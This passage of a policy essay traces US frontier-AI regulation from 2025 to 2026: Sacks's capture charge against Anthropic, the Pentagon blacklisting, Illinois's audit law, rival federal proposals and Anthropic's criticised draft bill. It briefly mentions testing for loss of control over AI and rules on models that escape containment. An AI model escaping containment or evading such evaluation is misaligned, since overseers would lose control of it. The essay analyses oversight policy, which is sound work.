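A week later Amodei published a longer reply. He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He described the company's opposition to the moratorium as disagreement with "a single proposed amendment". He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Fortune (2025) noted that he had disclosed his firm's investment in the company.

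Little evidence supports Sacks's accusation about the "frenzy". Anthropic did help defeat the moratorium, which left state legislatures free to act. But many of the state bills that OpenAI complained about in March 2025 had nothing to do with frontier models. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and the state senate had passed it 37 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed it.

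### Testing the capture charge

SB 53 is poorly suited to holding back start-ups. It places no duties on companies that train only smaller models, or on those that adapt another company's large model without using more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. A start-up that trains a frontier model and has less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents and publish facts that most companies would put on their websites anyway. The penalty clause does not mention developers of this size. Amodei said Anthropic supported the revenue exemption and had proposed an early version of it.

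It is also unclear what Anthropic would gain over OpenAI and Google, which have the same duties and already did most of what the law requires. The maximum fine of $1 million would not hurt any of them. At the annual revenue rate of $7 billion that Amodei gave in October 2025, Anthropic took in that much about every 75 minutes. But the law offers some protection against competitors that disclose less. In 2024 Anthropic had complained that some companies still had no safety policy and that others were vague about theirs. A company that already pays for testing and disclosure benefits when the law makes its rivals pay too, and Anthropic said this quite openly in its endorsement.

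Critics have made similar accusations about other proposals to regulate frontier developers. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who later helped lead Newsom's expert group, said that SB 1047 "might protect the Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, though Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. When OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 in 2026, Darren Kimura of the software company AI Squared told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of compliance could become a "moat" around established companies, but added that the safeguards might still be needed.

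Sincere concern can be distinguished from commercial interest only in cases where they would lead a company to different positions. SB 1047 is a partial example. A company that wanted to keep competitors out should have welcomed the strict original bill, yet Anthropic asked Wiener to soften it, which counts against Sacks's view. The request also makes Anthropic look less like a company that puts safety first, although it gave a respectable reason, that safety research was too young for rigid rules. Amodei offered Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control as another example, since the company gives up revenue by doing so. But Anthropic also lobbies for chip controls that hold back Chinese developers, some of which compete with it.

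SB 53 required Anthropic to do roughly what it was already doing, so the endorsement is weak evidence of what the company would give up for safety. Stronger evidence would be internal documents about why Anthropic backed particular bills, or its support for a rule that delayed its own best model but not its rivals' models.

### Sacks's argument in 2026

Sacks made a better argument in August 2026, after he had left his White House role. The dispute began when the investor Gavin Baker claimed on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) covers the exchange that followed. Sacks wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices known for their queues.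 He argued that models would wait for testing and approval while China's developers carried on. He said Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize".

Neither SB 53's thresholds nor proof of Amodei's sincerity answers this. If Anthropic persuades people that only a few careful organisations can be trusted with powerful models, those organisations will end up with the power, whatever Anthropic's motives were. A modest disclosure law could be the first step. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and legislators wrote in its preamble that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. In 2024 Anthropic itself expected that more prescriptive rules might make sense within two or three years, and by 2026 it was calling for binding rules. Quartz (2026) reported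 in July that Amodei denied wanting to ban open models or shield his company from competition, but wanted a rule for all sufficiently capable models. If that rule were based purely on capability, it would also cover small companies whose models were capable enough.

Amodei replied to Baker that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what is in it, and that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. That concentration is a problem for Sacks's position too, since leaving AI unregulated doesn't make computing cheaper. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs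 far less than training a frontier model, and an extra burden matters more when there are few competitors.

Sacks's objection to queues has most force against licensing, and much less against a transparency law like SB 53.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic continued to work for the government after the quarrel over regulation. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February, four months after Sacks's attack, that the military and other national security agencies were using Claude extensively. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) That month, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in conflict over the terms of that use. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", as Amodei recounted in an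 interview transcribed by The Singju Post. Trump accused the company of selfishly endangering American troops, and he and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blacklisted it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei answered that "we are patriotic Americans" and that crossing Anthropic's red lines would be contrary to American values.

The administration's hostility therefore had at least two causes. Sacks attacked Anthropic over regulation, and the blacklisting followed its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Some critics also accused Claude of left-wing bias, which Amodei had tried to rebut in his October statement. These grievances may well have reinforced one another, because officials who already saw Anthropic as an opponent had less reason to compromise. The company had also announced its election gift that same February. But a company that had never supported a state AI law could also have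 been blacklisted for refusing the same contract terms.

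## Outside audits: OpenAI's change of position and Anthropic's draft federal bill

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers, and the first to require them to pay for an annual outside audit. OpenAI endorsed the law. Three months earlier it had backed a bill in the same legislature that would have shielded AI companies from lawsuits.

### The Illinois bills

Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced the earlier bill, SB 3444, on 4 February, according to PPC Land. It limited frontier developers' liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or property damage of at least $1 billion. The protection applied only if the company published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*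 (Tolomia, 2026).

SB 3444 would still have protected a company that was careless but not reckless. If, in the hypothetical case, somebody used the model to make the virus and 200 people died, the victims' families would have to show that the managers were reckless. The test results from April might well be enough. But if the testers had done their work badly and found nothing, the families would probably lose, so the bill would have given companies a reason not to test too carefully.

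OpenAI's support for SB 3444 was consistent with its 2025 submission to the White House, which also asked for liability protection. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report incidents. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought SB 3444 was markedly weak and unlikely to pass.

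OpenAI later withdrew its support for the liability clause and endorsed a third bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", in a statement quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic also endorsed the bill, while the trade associations NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it.

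SB 315 resembles California's SB 53 in most respects, but it adds the yearly audit that Wiener had to give up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules for auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers must also let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on those reports.

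*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The law does not require them to test the model itself. Altman had asked the Senate for such tests in 2023, along with a licence. OpenAI therefore endorsed less in Illinois than it had once proposed, though clearly more than the voluntary scheme it wanted in 2025. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped in negotiations that, according to the NYU centre, industry heavily influenced.

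### Matching laws or stricter ones

OpenAI called its new approach to the states "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws, without waiting for Congress, until companies in effect faced a single standard, which could then become the federal one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the laws of California, New York and Illinois already had nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. The approach offered OpenAI much of the uniformity it had wanted from preemption without requiring a vote in Congress, where supporters of preemption had already lost once.

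The plan works only if states are willing to copy each other. Illinois had already departed from the pattern by adding audits, and Anthropic wanted each new state to go further than the last. The Massachusetts senate considered a proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over it. The evaluations would happen three times as often as the Illinois audits. The evaluators would also have to judge whether the model is dangerous, so a company could no longer satisfy them by following an undemanding plan of its own.

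### The June proposals to Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic both published federal proposals in June 2026. OpenAI's blueprint came out on 2 June, a day after Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI now accepted that federal evaluation of the most capable models should be mandatory, but the evaluator would have no power to block a release. Altman argued that month that the government should pay for testing but not require its approval. Under the blueprint, the company in the hypothetical case could no longer refuse to take its model to the federal laboratory in April.

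Eight days later Amodei called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts the speed of AI with the slowness of politics. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and the automation of AI research.

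Anthropic published a framework with the essay. Under it, developers would release a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, the framework also included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers could not pick the most lenient one. Anthropic wrote that federal law should override state law only if it was at least as strict, and that preemption "should be surgical".

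By June, both companies accepted compulsory testing but disagreed about what should happen after a bad result. Even Anthropic was asking for less than the licensing Altman had wanted in 2023.

### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* summarises the draft as combining transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection with "independent verification organizations" to check on developers, and restricting state AI laws for three years. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thought it the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much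 state law. The two representatives introduced the frontier-model bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Within days, several safety advocates and Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, attacked the bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) contains a comparison that explains most of their anger.

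Both bills require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act sets conditions for who may do this work. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had described this danger in June, but its draft omitted the rating and assignment system it had proposed as a remedy.

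To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. If the evaluator in the hypothetical case reported in May that the filters failed, the department would have to prepare its own detailed case and persuade a judge before 1 June. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the release would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from letting the release go ahead. A sensible judge would presumably consider that anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that the text does not require it.

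The two bills were closer on state law. Both would override the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois and leave child safety laws in place. But Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. If so, the draft did not meet the standard Anthropic had set in June, that a federal law should be at least as strict as the state laws it replaces.

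The draft also gave the Commerce Department no authority to define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. That is a strange choice for a company whose chief executive had just compared politics to Treebeard, the slow-moving character in The Lord of the Rings. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

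Hashim's explanation was that the administration had targeted Anthropic, and that the company now cared most about protecting itself. This is plausible, since a company that the president has blacklisted has good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. But the same judge would protect every less careful developer, and fear of the administration doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

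### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X. He said that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language, that the company had shared it with a small number of offices, and that it left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argued with it point by point.

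Cimino made his largest concessions on preemption. He said it should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said one reason to include it was that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law that left both the states and Washington free to regulate. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that such a trade required a very strong federal standard and that the draft did not contain one.

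They disagreed more deeply about blocking models. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, but he thought the power to halt a model was so great that the law had to guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz answered that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He noted that even workplace-safety law lets officials obtain a temporary order before the employer has been heard. He also took the risk of abuse seriously, but thought a formal power, open to quick challenge in court, would be better than the improvised pressure the government had already used against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

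Cimino defended the draft's threshold for catastrophic risk by saying it came directly from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to look at it again. The critics were asking Anthropic to go beyond a standard that most of them had accepted a year before. Mowshowitz admitted this, writing that the old threshold had been a compromise and that the Hugging Face break-in had changed what safety advocates could reasonably demand.

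### Amodei's principles and his admission

Amodei had meanwhile started arguing for a slower pace of development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he followed this with five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

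1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to submit to testing and audits.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. A "speed limit" would make a company wait before it used a new model to help build the next one.
5. The law would govern the pace of frontier development.

Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, Parekh (2026) reported, which would reverse the October draft's approach.

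Anthropic began to apply some of this to itself. Parekh (2026) described a waiting period of 14 days before a new model may help to improve its successor, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. The waiting period is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require. The training delay holds back only Anthropic, so a company that wanted only to burden competitors would not choose it. The delay may not have cost Anthropic much, since its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, although one morning's price is weak evidence of the long-term effect.

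Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the proposals met with little enthusiasm outside the company. On 7 December Amodei discussed the leaked draft again, saying that congressional offices had asked for the text and that his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document. He said that the language on preemption was too broad and that he had not read the draft himself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reported that he promised to lobby in person, in the states as well as in Washington.

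His admission makes it less likely that the draft expressed his considered view. It also means that Anthropic gave legislators a bill its chief executive had not read, on a subject he calls urgent. A congressional office can copy wording from a draft bill far more easily than from an essay, so the text his staff circulated might have had more effect on the law than anything he published that year.

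### What the companies' staff wanted

On 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a signatory, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by early August.

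The first column of figures below comes from a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication. Andrew Trask calculated the percentages using slightly higher counts from that evening and staff numbers from LinkedIn, and they are reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of staff |
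|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated |

Anthropic employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI employees. The figure for Google is less reliable because Trask divided by roughly 10,200 people, about the size of its DeepMind laboratory rather than the whole company.

The letter was conditional, so people could sign it while opposing any slowdown in 2026, and signing did not show what they thought about audits or state laws. A missing signature is also weak evidence, because Trask counted within hours of publication and his staff totals include people in sales and accounting. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could sign without contradicting their company's public position. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected trouble for signing. The 62 signatories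 at Meta are perhaps better evidence of independent opinion, since their employer was paying for election campaigns to keep state rules light.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with the group. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

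Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The dispute matters for audits either way, because an evaluator depends on employees to explain what it sees and to volunteer information it has not asked for. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Amodei proposed giving evaluators the same access as employees, which would make them less dependent on what individual staff dared to tell them.

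### The White House accord

Ten days before it announced the dismissals, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Under a White House timetable that Reuters reported in December, the six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the first audits under the Illinois law.

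Google and Meta thus agreed to outside auditors less than three months after Illinois required them over the objections of an association they both belong to. Illinois can enforce its requirement, whereas a company that abandons the accord would be breaking a promise to the president, who told foreign leaders in November that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Under the timetable, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.
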